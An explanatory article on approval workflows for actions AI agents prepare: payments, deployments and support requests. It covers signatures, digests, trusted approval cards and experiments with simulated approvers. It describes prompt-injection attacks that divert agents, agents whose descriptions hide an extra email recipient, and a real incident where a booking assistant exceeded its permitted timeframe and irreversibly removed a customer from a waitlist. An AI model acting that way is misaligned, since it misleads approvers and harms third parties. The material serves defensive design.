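# Approval workflows for agent-prepared treasury payments, production deployments and support verification in companies

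## The three workflows and the terms they share

In an approval workflow, one party prepares an action and another must agree to it before it happens. Companies have long handled payments this way, and the same idea now applies to work that AI agents prepare. An *agent* is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out tasks such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or filling in a payment form, whereas a plain chatbot only returns text. The agent prepares a consequential action, and a person approves that exact action on a device the agent cannot control.

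### From an invoice to the bank

Suppose a packaging supplier sends a company an invoice for €48,200, due on 30 June. An agent in the finance department opens it, finds the matching purchase order and delivery note, looks up the supplier's account number in the company's own records and drafts the payment. The draft is an *action record*, a complete, structured statement of what will happen: payee, account, amount, currency, date and invoice number. The agent cannot send the payment because a separate service, the *executor*, holds the bank credentials. The executor carries out an action only after checking its approval.

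The record goes to a finance manager's *approval device*, a separate piece of hardware on which a person reads and approves actions. Its screen shows an *approval card*: pay this supplier €48,200, into this account, on 30 June, for this invoice. She compares the card with the invoice and with what she knows of the supplier, and approves. The device signs the record. The executor checks the signature against the payment it is about to send, then passes the order to the bank, which moves the money. If someone changed the account number after she approved, the signature no longer fits and the executor stops. (Where a bank offers its own approval features, the bank can do some of this checking itself.)

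The corporate treasury, the department that manages a company's cash, handles payments like this. Swift, the network that carries payment messages between banks, lists treasury's duties in *Treasury management in the modern world* as getting payments made and received on time, keeping money available where the business needs it, managing relations with banks and limiting financial risk. Swift also calls treasury "a real and obvious target for fraudsters and criminals".

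Software deployments can follow the same route. Production is the system that customers use, as opposed to the copies engineers use for testing, and deploying means installing a new version there. Google's *Canarying Releases* describes the work as "getting code from a repository into a running production system", where a repository is the shared store of source code. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug in an online shop's checkout page. A build system turns the source code into a *build artifact*, the packaged software that production will run, and the agent prepares a record of which artifact should go where, and why. An engineer approves the record on a separate device, and a deployment service, here the executor, installs the artifact. A bad version can stop every customer from paying, so the engineer also wants to see a *risk level*, a rating of how likely the deployment is to cause harm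 and how serious that harm would be.

Support messages need a slightly different check. Companies depend on software and equipment from other firms, whose support staff sometimes do need something from the customer, such as a temporary login to investigate a fault, a log file, or a security fix installed that day. Employees cannot refuse all such requests, so a fraudster can gain by faking one. Suppose someone writes in the name of the company's accounting-software vendor and asks for an administrator account for a technician before five o'clock. An agent can find the open support case and draft the new account, but the employee first needs to know whether the vendor sent the message. If it did, creating the account still requires its own record and approval.

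### Why the agent should not act alone

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cyber agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes an agent as an AI model connected to tools, outside data, memory and a way of planning, and intended to run without continuous human intervention. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's access. The attacker then alters contracts and approves payments, and these actions look legitimate in the logs because they were made through a trusted agent.

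That scenario is invented and needs an attacker. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports a real case from August 2026 that involved no attacker. An AI assistant working for a customer of an Australian gym changed the booking system to reserve classes beyond the permitted timeframe. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. In a notice on the incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised having a person review and approve what agents do. The stakes were tiny, but the user had agreed only to a goal and not to the step the agent took towards it, which an approval naming the exact action would have covered.

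Long before there were agents, accountants guarded against untrustworthy preparers with *separation of duties*, the rule that whoever prepares an action may not also approve it. Fraud then requires at least two people to collude. NIST's *SoD*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, gives the example that the person who authorises paychecks should not also be able to prepare them. A company can enforce the rule by fixing roles in advance so that nobody holds both, or by checking at the time of each action that different people prepare and approve it. The two-person rule works the second way, since any authorised person may take the first step and any *other* authorised person may take the second. OWASP's *Separation of duties*, from a software-security foundation, also asks for a separate party to monitor the action.

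Existing tools already support parts of these workflows. GitHub, a widely used code-hosting service, lets a company bar whoever starts a deployment from approving it, according to its documentation, *Deployments and environments*. When a deployment target requires approval, GitHub also withholds that target's stored credentials from the job until a reviewer approves the deployment.

However, agents make it harder to count the parties. If a clerk tells an agent to prepare a payment and then approves it herself, both have handled the payment but only the clerk has decided anything. Her approval can catch the agent's mistakes, but protecting against a dishonest clerk requires an approver other than the person who instructed the agent. The company therefore needs to know who gave the instruction. The hardware maker Ledger points out in *Don’t Give the Agent the Keys* (2026) that an agent's identity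 shows which agent made a request, but doesn't by itself show who told the agent to make it.

To avoid approving every small step, companies usually grant a *standing permission*, which is an approval given in advance for a class of actions within stated limits, such as payments under €500 to existing suppliers. People have to set those limits. The six agencies recommend that system designers or operators decide when an action needs human approval, and that companies never leave this decision to the agent.

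### Why the place of approval matters

The finance manager could have clicked "approve" in a window on the same laptop where the agent works. *The Ideal OS For AI Is A Message-Passing Microkernel* (2026), by Foundation, another company that makes security hardware, objects to that arrangement. The same computer may read a malicious email, plan the action, display the approval prompt and hold the credential, so whoever controls it controls what the manager sees. They may also control the click, because an operating system cannot reliably tell a person's action from that of software running in their logged-in session. If the credential is on the same machine, an intruder may not need the approval at all.

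An approval device is meant to prevent the agent from changing what the approver sees or giving the approval itself. It needs its own way for the person to approve and a *trusted display*, a screen that neither the agent nor the computer it runs on can alter or imitate. Hardware wallets, which people use to approve cryptocurrency transactions, have such screens. A *security key*, a small device that signs a login or approval when touched, usually has no screen, so the touch confirms that someone was present, but the key doesn't show them what they are approving.

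Approval on the agent's own computer still has some value. If the agent misreads €4,820 as €48,200 and nobody has tampered with the laptop, the approval window shows the wrong amount and an attentive manager refuses the payment. The protection fails when the computer is compromised, which is when the company most needs it. Foundation and Ledger sell separate approval devices, so they have a commercial interest in recommending them, but the argument about a shared machine does not depend on who makes it. It is harder to judge how much a company gains by buying separate devices, and Foundation gives no figures. The six agencies, which have nothing to sell, recommend human approval before high-impact actions and cryptographic signing of authorised commands, but do not ask for separate approval hardware.

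### Digests and signatures

Two pieces of cryptography link what the executor sends to what the separate screen showed. Without that link, the executor could send something else, and the screen would help little.

A *digest* is a short value that a computer calculates from a record. The same record always gives the same digest, and changing any part of it, even one digit of the account number, gives a different one. With a sound method, nobody can in practice construct a second record with the same digest. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters whether the record is one line or a thousand pages, so a digest is a convenient stand-in for the full record.

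Anyone can calculate a digest, so it is no evidence of approval. That comes from a digital signature. The approval device keeps a secret number, its private key, which never leaves it. The executor has a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. When the manager approves record $r$, the device calculates the digest $H(r)$ and combines it with the private key:

$$s = \text{Sign}(k_{\text{private}}, H(r))$$

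Later the executor takes the record it is about to carry out, $r'$, calculates the digest afresh and tests whether

$$\text{Verify}(k_{\text{public}}, H(r'), s)$$

succeeds. In practice it succeeds only if $r'$ and $r$ are identical. The result is a *bound approval*: it is valid for one action record only, because the approver's device signed that record or its digest. An ordinary login is much looser. It opens a session, and any number of actions can follow under the same name.

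Checking the signature mathematically can show that a particular key signed the record, but not that the manager was the one holding the device or that she read the card before she pressed the button.

### Foundation's proposal

Foundation's essay *The Missing AI Layer Is Not Security. It's Authority* (25 June 2026) covers all three workflows. In the treasury case, an agent prepares a payment and a human approves that exact payment on trusted hardware. In the software case, production access requires an approval that clearly shows the commit (the identifier of one exact version of the source code), the environment (the set of running systems that will receive it), the risk level, and the ticket (the work-tracking entry that explains the change). In the support case, a user can verify a real support message instead of trusting an email, a phone call or a browser pop-up.

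Each of these is a single sentence beginning with "Imagine". The support case is the least detailed, with nothing on how the check would work or who would hold the keys. Foundation also sells hardware for the purpose. Its Passport Prime device went on general sale in May with a Bitcoin wallet, security keys, storage for login codes, a vault for secrets and encrypted file storage (Foundation, 2026). Foundation listed approval flows for agents among the things that outside developers could build on it.

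More useful than the sketches are the five conditions that Foundation sets for an approval to carry real human authority:

1. The request is specific. The person sees the exact action, such as the amount and destination, the file, the deployment or the change of policy.
2. The display is trusted. The final approval happens on a surface that neither the agent nor a compromised computer controls.
3. The policy is outside the agent's reach. The agent may work within the rules but cannot rewrite them, lower a threshold or approve its own exception.
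4. The approval is bound to the request, and leaves a receipt of who approved, on what device, for which exact action.
5. Ordinary people can understand what they are authorising.

An engineer can test most of these conditions by inspecting a system. To test the fifth, a company has to watch its finance managers use an approval card and see whether they understand it. Foundation reports no such trial.

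All five are modeled on Bitcoin, where nobody can reverse a payment once it has gone out, so the owner has to know what a transaction does before signing it. Engineers, by contrast, can often return production to the previous version, and a bank can sometimes recover a payment if it learns of the problem soon enough. The case for a separate device is therefore strongest where a mistake would be both large and permanent.

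### Who approved, what they approved, and whether it was wise

An approval can be sound in one respect and useless in another, so it helps to keep three questions apart.

| Task | Who approved? | What did they approve? | Was it wise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Was it the finance manager, or someone holding her device? | This amount, to this account, on this date | Does the company owe this money, and is the account really the supplier's? |
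| Deployment | Was it an engineer other than the one who started it? | This build artifact, in this environment | Will the new version work under real use? |
| Support request | Did the vendor send the message, and which employee agreed to it? | This account, with these rights, until this hour | Does the technician need that access? |

Most of the new proposals address the first two columns. In September 2026 the biometrics company iProov proposed an experimental protocol that would bind a provider's assertion of human presence and approval to a machine-readable action (McConvey, 2026, *iProov's experimental HAPS protocol aims to close governance gaps for AI agents*). Ledger suggests that auditors ask what the agent proposed, who was allowed to instruct it, which policy applied and who set it, what the screen displayed, who signed, when, and for which exact action. A company that can answer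 these questions has a very good record of who and what, but none of them covers whether the action was a good idea.

Foundation acknowledges that a secure system "can faithfully execute the wrong request". Suppose a fraudster had persuaded the packaging supplier's customer to change the supplier's account number in its records a week before the invoice came. The agent copies the new number and the approval card shows it, both correctly. The manager approves, the signature is valid, the digests match, and €48,200 goes to the fraudster. To prevent this, someone has to check the account number against a source the fraudster has not touched, for example by calling the supplier on a telephone number the customer already had.

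## Recording the exact action and tying the approval to it

A signature protects a record only after the record is made, so it cannot correct an account number that was already false at that point. This protection is of little use unless one service turns the agent's request into the record and only that record can reach the bank.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) describes Agent Step-Up, an open-source gateway for this purpose. A gateway is a service on its own computer that every consequential request must pass through. In this design, it is also the executor. None of its cryptography is new, as the paper acknowledges, and most other designs use the same steps.

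### From request to record

The agent has a temporary pass to the gateway but no bank credentials. It sends the gateway the name of a tool, such as the payment tool, and the tool's arguments, such as payee and amount. It may add a plain-language explanation, which the gateway leaves out of the record.

The gateway then writes the record itself. The record contains the tool, the kind of effect (paying, sending, deleting and so on), every argument with its type, every recipient or account affected, the user, the agent, the session, and the times of issue and expiry. Each tool has a fixed list of permitted arguments, and the gateway refuses a call that contains any other. A call may carry only one amount and one currency. These rules prevent a call from including a second recipient or amount that a later check might overlook.

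Next comes the format. A computer can write the same payment in many ways, with the payee before the amount or after it, with extra spaces, with 48250 or 48250.00. People would call these the same payment, but each version would have a different digest. The gateway therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which the internet standards body IETF published in 2020. JCS fixes the order of the fields, the spacing and the way numbers appear. With $r$ as the action record, the digest is

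$$h = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(r))$$

An ambiguous or inconsistent format can defeat the approval even if the hash is strong. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which presents a protocol for letting agents use secrets they never see, describes two ways this can happen. Two different payments may be written as the same characters, so approval of one also covers the other. Or the approver's device and the executor may write the same payment differently, so the executor may run something other than what the device displayed. Kodathala and colleagues found a mild case of inconsistent formatting in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, where three of five sample decimal numbers would have produced a different digest in a checker written in another programming language. That error is safe because it only blocks valid actions, but it could still hold up legitimate payments at the end of a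 quarter.

*Faramesh* (Fatmi, 2026) sets the more ambitious goal of producing the same record for requests that mean the same thing, whichever agent framework or protocol they came from. A company with several agents could then write its approval rules once for all of them.

The record also has to contain the actual values, such as the supplier's account number. If it contained only "pay supplier 118" and the executor looked up the account number when it sent the money, anyone able to edit the supplier list could redirect the payment without changing the digest. Yu and colleagues rule this out by forbidding the executor from accepting anything between approval and action that would affect what the approver authorised.

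### What the device signs

Once the record is written, the gateway applies the company's policy and either allows the action, refuses it, or asks a person to decide. Typical reasons for asking are a first payment to a new recipient, an amount over a threshold, or a run of small payments that together exceed a limit. If a person must decide, the gateway stores the record as a pending approval and gives the agent only an identifier. It sends the approval card directly to the approver's phone, so the agent never handles the card or the data that the phone will sign.

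The phone signs a value called the challenge:

$$c = \text{SHA-256}(\text{JCS}(\{\text{purpose},\ h,\ \text{id},\ n,\ g\}))$$

Here "id" is the identifier of this request, and $n$ is a nonce, a random number used only once. If the approver grants a standing permission at the same time, $g$ is the digest of that permission; otherwise it is empty. The purpose is a fixed label that marks the signature as an approval. The record already contains the expiry and session, so $h$ covers them.

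| Element under the signature | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| Digest of the record | A change to the payee, account, amount or any other field |
| Request identifier and nonce | Use of one approval for a second execution |
| Expiry time | Use of an old approval after circumstances have changed |
| User and session | Use of the approval in another session |
| Purpose label | Presenting a signature made for something else, such as a login, as an approval |

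A signature stays mathematically valid forever, so the nonce and the expiry work only if the executor checks the time and records which approvals have been used. It also has to check an approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step, or two requests arriving together could both pass. In the protocol of Yu and colleagues, each nonce has a lifetime of minutes, and the executor marks it as used even when a later check fails.

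*Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) adds several fields. Schrock works for a vendor, EMILIA Protocol, and the document is an individual draft submitted to the IETF. Its sample approval lasts fifteen minutes and names the one service that may accept it. It also includes a digest of the policy in force, so the approval fails if the policy has since changed. If two people must approve, each signs a separate nonce and a number shared by both, so nobody can combine signatures from different occasions. The sample wire transfer includes the beneficiary's account number only as a hash, which keeps the number private but prevents the approver from comparing it with an invoice. To display the real number, a device would have to receive it separately and first check it against the hash.

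When the executor has verified the signature, it runs the stored record. It does not run whatever the agent sends along with the identifier.

In most designs, the executor can use the bank credential at any time, and only its own software makes it check for an approval first. Yu and colleagues instead have the executor keep the credential encrypted, so that decrypting it requires a key derived on the approver's side. The approver's device supplies the material for that key during the same touch that makes the signature. A thief who copies the executor's database therefore gets nothing usable. However, the credential is readable in the executor's memory while a payment is going out, and protecting it there requires special hardware.

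### One payment, step by step

Suppose a haulage firm has invoiced the company for €48,250, payable on 15 July into an account whose number ends in 4417.

1. The agent sends the gateway a payment request with the payee, account, amount, currency, date and invoice number.
2. The gateway checks the arguments, writes the action record and stores it.
3. The company's policy requires a person for payments above €10,000, so the gateway opens a pending approval and returns its identifier to the agent.
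4. The gateway calculates the record's digest, h1.
5. The finance manager's device shows a card made from the stored record. She compares it with the invoice and approves. The device signs a challenge containing h1, the identifier and the nonce.
6. The agent asks the gateway to go ahead. The gateway checks the signature and the time, marks the approval as used and sends the stored payment to the bank.

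If one digit changes so that the account number ends in 4418, the changed record has a new digest, h2. Where execution stops depends on when the digit changes.

If the agent misreads the number before step 1, the gateway stores the wrong account and calculates h2 instead of h1. The card then shows an account ending in 4418, and a signature over h2 would be valid. Only the manager can stop this payment, by noticing the wrong digit at step 5.

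If the agent submits the changed account after she has approved, execution stops at step 6. The gateway compares h2 with h1, reports a mismatch and sends nothing. If the agent sends only the identifier, the gateway uses its stored copy, and the money goes to the account ending in 4417.

Somebody might also alter the stored copy. Kodathala and colleagues treat the gateway's storage as trusted, so their claims don't cover this case. An executor can still catch the change by recalculating the digest immediately before sending. It gets h2 and builds the challenge from that, so the signature made over h1 fails. This check takes very little computation and is worth adding wherever other staff or programs can write to the database. Once the order is inside the bank's own systems, the signature helps only if the bank checks it too.

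If the connection to the bank fails at step 6, the approval is used up and nobody knows whether the money has gone. Retrying automatically could pay the haulier twice. Schrock requires software to report such an outcome as indeterminate and not to retry blindly, which in a treasury means checking with the bank before sending the payment again.

### Approvals that name less than the action

Many approval steps cover more than one payment. If a manager approves a session while looking at a haulier's invoice, that approval also covers a payment to somebody else ten minutes later. Approving a tool has the same defect because the approval doesn't specify the account or the amount, and it often lasts longer. A six-digit code from an app can approve any payment unless the issuer ties it to the amount and payee, as European rules require for remote payments. In Kodathala and colleagues' scripted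 trials, session approvals failed every time the agent changed the action afterwards.

An agent's summary fails in a different way. The gateway may work correctly, so that the device signs the digest of the true record and the executor runs exactly that record. But the manager agreed to a sentence the agent wrote, such as "pay the July haulage invoice". Her signature then shows that her device signed this payment, even though she never saw the account it went to.

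Standing permissions are deliberately broad, but a signature can still limit them. In Agent Step-Up, a person who approves a card can tick "allow similar". The gateway then builds the permission from the record just approved. Amounts may vary up to a cap and free text up to a set length, while all other fields, including recipients and accounts, stay fixed. The permission also has a maximum number of uses, a total limit and an expiry, and it applies to one tool in one session.

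Developers who add an approval step with common agent software often get one that, by default, doesn't reliably bind the approval to the exact action. Kodathala and colleagues audited ten runtimes (frameworks for running agents) and could measure binding in eight approval mechanisms. The binding held in three of them. In a fourth, it held against ordinary callers but not against someone able to write to the mechanism's database. The other four could run something different from what the person had approved. Five mechanisms could also execute twice on one approval. A careful team can close several of these gaps itself, so these results for the defaults don't apply to every product built on them.

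### Getting the request to another device

The request also has to reach the manager's device without the agent being able to alter it. Several standards and drafts each specify part of how to do this.

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) lets an application request approval on a device other than the one where the request began. The login company Auth0 sells it for use with agents, and Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents* describes the sequence. The application contacts an authorisation server, the service that issues permissions, without opening a browser window. The server notifies the user's phone, the user approves or refuses, and the server passes the answer back. A short "binding message" can show the user what the request is for. In Auth0's sample code the application writes that message, so it has the same weakness as a summary written by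 an agent. If the user approves, the server issues a token that works for whoever holds it, but the user's device does not sign the payment details.

Rich authorization requests (RAR) replace the free text with separate fields for details such as payee, account and amount. A company can send them through CIBA. The RAR standard leaves each industry or service to define which fields a payment request must have. The result is still a permission for the application. Schrock notes that neither RAR nor the login protocol it extends produces a named person's signature over the exact action.

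In an ordinary login with WebAuthn, the web standard behind passkeys, a website sends a random challenge and the user's device signs it together with the site's address. Agent Step-Up sends $c$ instead of the random challenge, so the passkey signature covers the payment. A company can therefore use phones and security keys it already has. But WebAuthn doesn't make the device display what it signs. The manager sees only what the web page shows her, so the company has to trust the page to show the payment she is actually signing.

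In *CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025), when an agent's request needs confirmation, the service that will carry out the action, such as an airline or a bank, accepts the request without acting on it. The service returns three web addresses: one for a confirmation server, one for the pending transaction and one for the eventual result. The user's browser goes to the confirmation server, which logs the user in, fetches the details directly from the service and displays them. The agent only passes on the addresses, so it cannot change the details. The service signs the details in advance, and the confirmation server adds its own signature when the user agrees.

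Much of CHEQ is unfinished. The signature format is still "TBD", and the draft leaves user authentication to existing methods. Although the draft requires protection against reuse, its sample object has a date but no expiry or nonce. Because the approver's device signs nothing, anyone reading the record later has to trust the confirmation server's account of what the user did.

AP2, which Google developed for shopping by agents, uses signed mandates. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes a checkout mandate, which covers what the buyer is buying, and a payment mandate, which covers how they pay. When the buyer is present, the merchant signs the final basket and a "trusted surface" displays it. The buyer then uses their key to sign both mandates, which contain the basket's digest. A buyer who will be away signs an open mandate with limits, such as a budget and a list of permitted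 merchants, and the agent later signs a closed mandate for one purchase within those limits.

AP2 forbids running the trusted surface on a language model but allows it to be part of the same app as the agent. In one variant, the agent provider's key signs in place of the buyer's. Both arrangements suit a shopper with one phone but are less strict than approval on a separate device. AP2 also does not specify how the agent assembles a mandate, how one agent delegates to another, or how the parties use the evidence to settle a dispute. The larger obstacle for corporate treasuries is that the initial version supports cards, while real-time bank transfers are still planned.

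Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* defines a chain of signed credentials showing that an agent stayed within what a person delegated. According to Nishant Kaushik, chief technology officer of the FIDO Alliance, the industry association that promotes passkeys, AP2 defines how the parties create and share the user's authorisation, and Verifiable Intent defines how they prove it afterwards. Each party can receive only the part it needs, so the merchant need not see everything the card issuer sees. The credentials can set limits on merchants, items, payees, amounts and budgets. A criticism in an individual draft submitted to the IETF is that these limits do not tie the action to conditions at the time the agent acts. For a treasury payment, one such condition might be whether the goods have arrived.

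| Mechanism | Who signs the details | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CIBA | Nobody; a server issues a token | Final specification since 2021 |
| RAR | Nobody; a server grants a permission | Published IETF standard since 2023 |
| WebAuthn | The approver's device, if the challenge contains the digest | Web standard; Level 2 dates from 2021 |
| CHEQ | The service and the confirmation server | Draft of July 2025, expired 25 January 2026 |
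| AP2 | The buyer's key or the agent provider's; the agent's key within an open mandate | Version 0.2, now with the FIDO Alliance |
| Verifiable Intent | A chain of credentials that starts from the user | Draft 0.1, now with the FIDO Alliance |

The FIDO Alliance is using AP2 and Mastercard's contribution as the starting point for its own specifications, in a working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa. A company that builds on either one now should expect the format to change.

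### What a receipt can show

After the payment, the company keeps a signed receipt containing the action record, the challenge data and the signature. An auditor can check this receipt without relying on the company's own logs. To check an Agent Step-Up receipt, the auditor needs only the approver's public key and the web identity of the approval service. Some systems authenticate their records with a secret that both sides share, so anyone able to check a record could also have written it.

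Schrock's receipt also includes an entry from a directory of approvers' keys and evidence that the receipt is in a log whose operator has signed the log's state. A third party working offline can recalculate the digest and confirm that enough different approvers signed it, that none of them was the initiator, and that signing and use fell within the permitted time.

The receipt alone can't show whether the key is still valid today, or whether a separate executor accepted the same approval. It identifies a key, and the company's directory connects that key to Ms Chen in accounts. Whoever controls the directory could register their own key under her name, so Schrock wants the company, not the vendor that runs the approval service, to hold the directory's signing key. The receipt also doesn't establish that she understood the payment, that it was legal, or that the bank carried it out.

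Software can also fail to save the record of an approval. TYPO3's *ADR-132* (2026), a design decision from a web-publishing project, describes a defect in which the program logged a warning and carried on when this happened, so a destructive action could run with no record of who had approved it. It is safer to store the approval before running the action, and to stop if that fails.

A receipt can also be issued for an action that nothing would have blocked. Schrock distinguishes three kinds of deployment: those where the bank or payment system itself verifies the approval before acting, those where a gateway in front of it does so, and those that only produce receipts for the auditor. All three can issue genuine receipts, but in the third the payment would have gone out without one.

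### What the formal proofs assume

Kodathala and colleagues modelled their gateway in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a security protocol and can prove that none exists within the model. They gave the agent the attacker's role. It chooses every request and explanation, sees every signature and everything the gateway returns, and can send the gateway any message at any time. All 53 statements they tested came out as expected. Tamarin proved that an action runs only if the person approved it beforehand, that each approval leads to at most one execution, and that a third party accepts a receipt only if the approver's device signed exactly its contents.

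The proof that the person approved the action assumes that the person decides from the gateway's card and ignores the agent's explanation, that only the real owner can register the first key for an account, and that the page that operates the device shows the same action it asks the device to sign. Tamarin found an attack when any one of these assumptions was removed. The proof of single use needs none of them.

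Without the assumption about the card, a company can conclude that the manager's device signed the payment, but not that she approved it. The company could have an authentic receipt for a payment she never meant to make, and the receipt would count as evidence against her.

The model also assumes that nobody can find two records with the same digest, and that different records produce different cards. The second assumption was checked by testing the code, which is weaker than a proof. The model omits expiry times and any free text that a standing permission allows to vary.

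Yu and colleagues prove six of their seven security properties under standard cryptographic assumptions. The seventh, keeping the credential secret in the executor's memory, needs the special hardware. Their proofs also assume that the display is complete and faithful and that the executor adds nothing of its own. Schrock's models cover replay and self-approval, but not clock accuracy, collusion between approvers or the correctness of the code that reads the records. One model is limited to exactly two approvers, so it doesn't cover a rule such as three approvals out of five.

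All these proofs cover only actions that pass through the gateway. If an old online-banking login can still release payments from the same account, the company has to find and close that route itself.

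## Showing the approver what will be done

When the agent writes what the finance manager reads, her consent is only as reliable as the agent, however strong the signature.

In an example from Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to send a report to a boss. The agent prepared an email that would also go to a second address, but left that address out of its description. All 15 language models acting as approvers approved the email when they saw only the description, and all 15 refused when they saw a card listing both recipients. After seeing the description, one model wrote, "The action matches the user's request exactly". It then refused the card because of "a recipient the user never requested".

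Trusted code, meaning software that the agent cannot change, should build the approval card from the action record. Any explanation from the agent should appear in a separate box that identifies the agent as its author. Two different records must never produce the same card. The sample card that comes with AP2, the shopping protocol, breaks this rule. It displays a name that the merchant chooses, while the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look alike. Kodathala and colleagues found a worse case in the form prompts of the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. A payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another produced identical prompts. The protocol's specification already tells developers to use a different mode for sensitive requests. Kodathala and colleagues also found that most of the agent frameworks they audited leave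 the card to the product's developers.

### One payment on two cards

Take the haulage invoice again: €48,250, payable on 15 July into an account ending in 4417. The names and numbers below are invented.

| | Before: the agent's description | After: a card built from the action record |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Pay the July haulage invoice | Pay €48,250.00 to Example Haulage Ltd |
| Account | Not shown | DE00 1000 0000 0012 3444 17 |
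| Date | "When due" | 15 July |
| Invoice | "The usual one" | No. 2291, received 16 June |
| Other recipients | Not shown | None |
| Compared with the last payment | Not shown | Same account; €3,100 more |
| Agent's explanation | The whole card | Closed box: "Written by the agent. May be wrong." |

The second card shows the full account number because the last four digits alone don't identify an account. If a payment or message has several recipients, the title should list them all, and the software should check whether the company has dealt with each one before.

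Comparing the payment with the last one helps the manager notice a misread account number. If the agent drafts the payment to account 4418, the card shows "New account" and the old number beside it. The executor has to take the old number from its own payment history, since an agent that supplied both numbers could make them match. The comparison won't flag a fraudulent account that the company paid last time, because the card will show "Same account".

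In Kodathala and colleagues' design, the card shortens a long value on a small screen only if it also shows a control to expand it and a warning that part of it is hidden. The card marks invisible or unusual characters, and puts text values in quotation marks so that the word "true" doesn't look like a yes-or-no setting. It lists field names that the agent chose in a separate section from its fixed labels, and flags any action that would run program code.

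Approval cards should show recognizable names instead of raw codes. "Supplier 118" should appear as the supplier's name, and a deployment card should name the system that will change, because most approvers can't identify it from a 40-character commit identifier alone. These names must come from a list the agent cannot edit, because otherwise the agent can still control what the card says.

Most of these rules counter specific attacks on earlier designs. They are sensible, but the experiments tested whole cards, so the results cannot show how much any single rule contributes.

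### Nine designs and five simulated approvers

In the experiments Kodathala and colleagues published in October 2026, every approver was either a language model or a program imitating a person, so the figures don't measure how often a finance manager would catch a bad payment.

They compared nine approval designs by running the same gateway with different features removed.

| Design | What the approver sees and does | What it lacks |
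|---|---|---|
| No approval | Nothing | Everything |
| Chat confirmation | A question, answered "yes" in the agent's own chat | A channel outside the agent's control |
| Agent's description | A card on a separate device, in the agent's words | A trusted account of the action |
| Session approval | A signed approval of the whole session | A link to one action |
| One-time code | A code to enter | A link to one action; a signature |
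| Payee and amount | A signed approval showing only those two fields | The other details |
| Trusted card on the agent's computer | A card built from the record | A second device; a signature |
| Trusted card on a phone | The same card, signed on the phone | Nothing |
| Trusted card without explanation | The phone card with the agent's text removed | Nothing |

Five kinds of simulated approver made the decisions. The first compared the whole card with the card that the user's task should have produced. No person is that thorough, so its results are an upper bound. The second, more human-like, read only the prominent fields and missed differences at fixed rates, such as 20% for a change before the @ sign in an email address. The third was careless and approved without reading 30% of the time. The fourth grew more likely to approve with each request, as a tired person might. The fifth believed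 the agent's text wherever it appeared. The researchers chose all these rates, so the results depend on their assumptions.

The approvers faced two sets of attacks. The first consisted of 28 scripted scenarios, run 27,108 times in total. The second came from AgentDojo, a public benchmark that plants instructions meant to divert an agent from ordinary tasks. The test used 609 pairs of a task and a planted instruction, from banking, travel, office work and workplace chat. An attack counted as successful only if a simulated ledger showed that the harmful action had happened, whatever the agent reported.

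Binding gave the clearest result. Four scenarios tested whether an approval could be misused after the person had given it, by changing the action, repeating it or exceeding a standing permission. Session approval allowed all four every time, while the full design never allowed any of them.

Binding cannot help if the approver agreed to the wrong action. The next table shows how often AgentDojo attacks succeeded when the agent described the harmful action as the one the user wanted.

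| Design | Approver compares the card with the task | Approver believes the agent's text |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| One-time code | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card on the agent's computer | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card on a phone | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without explanation | 3% | 5% |

For the careful approver, the trusted card cut the attack success rate from 54% to 3%, and from 67% to zero in the banking tasks. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the company's policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page. The card made no difference for the approver who believed the agent, because it still included the agent's explanation. Removing the explanation cut the rate for this approver to 5%.

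The payee-and-amount design also did fairly well against false descriptions, since it showed the approver no text from the agent. Its weakness appeared when the agent described its actions honestly and the human-like approver had to find the problem in the details. Attacks then succeeded 20% of the time, compared with 6% for the full card, because the screen didn't show an extra recipient or a suspicious message. A full card without the agent's explanation therefore looks like the safest default for human approvers. An explanation might help an honest agent's approver in ways these experiments did not measure, and a company that wants one can put it behind a separate tap.

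### Why the second device made no difference

The trusted card on the agent's own computer did as well as the card on a phone in every AgentDojo comparison and in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons. The other three differed only because the phone version offered standing permissions.

The set-up made this null result likely. The attacker controlled the agent but never the computer's display, so the card on the computer was always accurate and a second screen could only repeat it. Software also simulated the phone. Kodathala and colleagues report the null result openly, and argue for a separate device because the computer could be compromised and a signed receipt is valuable. They leave open whether picking up a second device makes people read more carefully.

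The result still helps a company decide what to do first. If its agent framework displays the agent's own description, replacing that with a trusted card on the same computer costs little and protects against false descriptions, even before the company buys any hardware.

### Language models as approvers

Some agent products already send approval requests to a language model instead of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual, such as a large payment the user had asked for. Each model saw every request in three forms: the agent's description, the trusted card with the agent's explanation, and the trusted card alone. Each model answered four times per request and form, for a total of 6,120 decisions.

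The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when shown the agent's description and 98% when shown the trusted card. Refusal rates for individual models ranged from 13% to 52% with the description and from 90% to 100% with the card. When the description left out the harmful part, as with the hidden email recipient, every model caught it from the card and none caught it from the description. The lowest refusal rate with the card was 88%, for requests that replaced the right value with a plausible wrong one, such as an account number with two digits swapped. An agent's accidental misreading of an invoice would look much the same.

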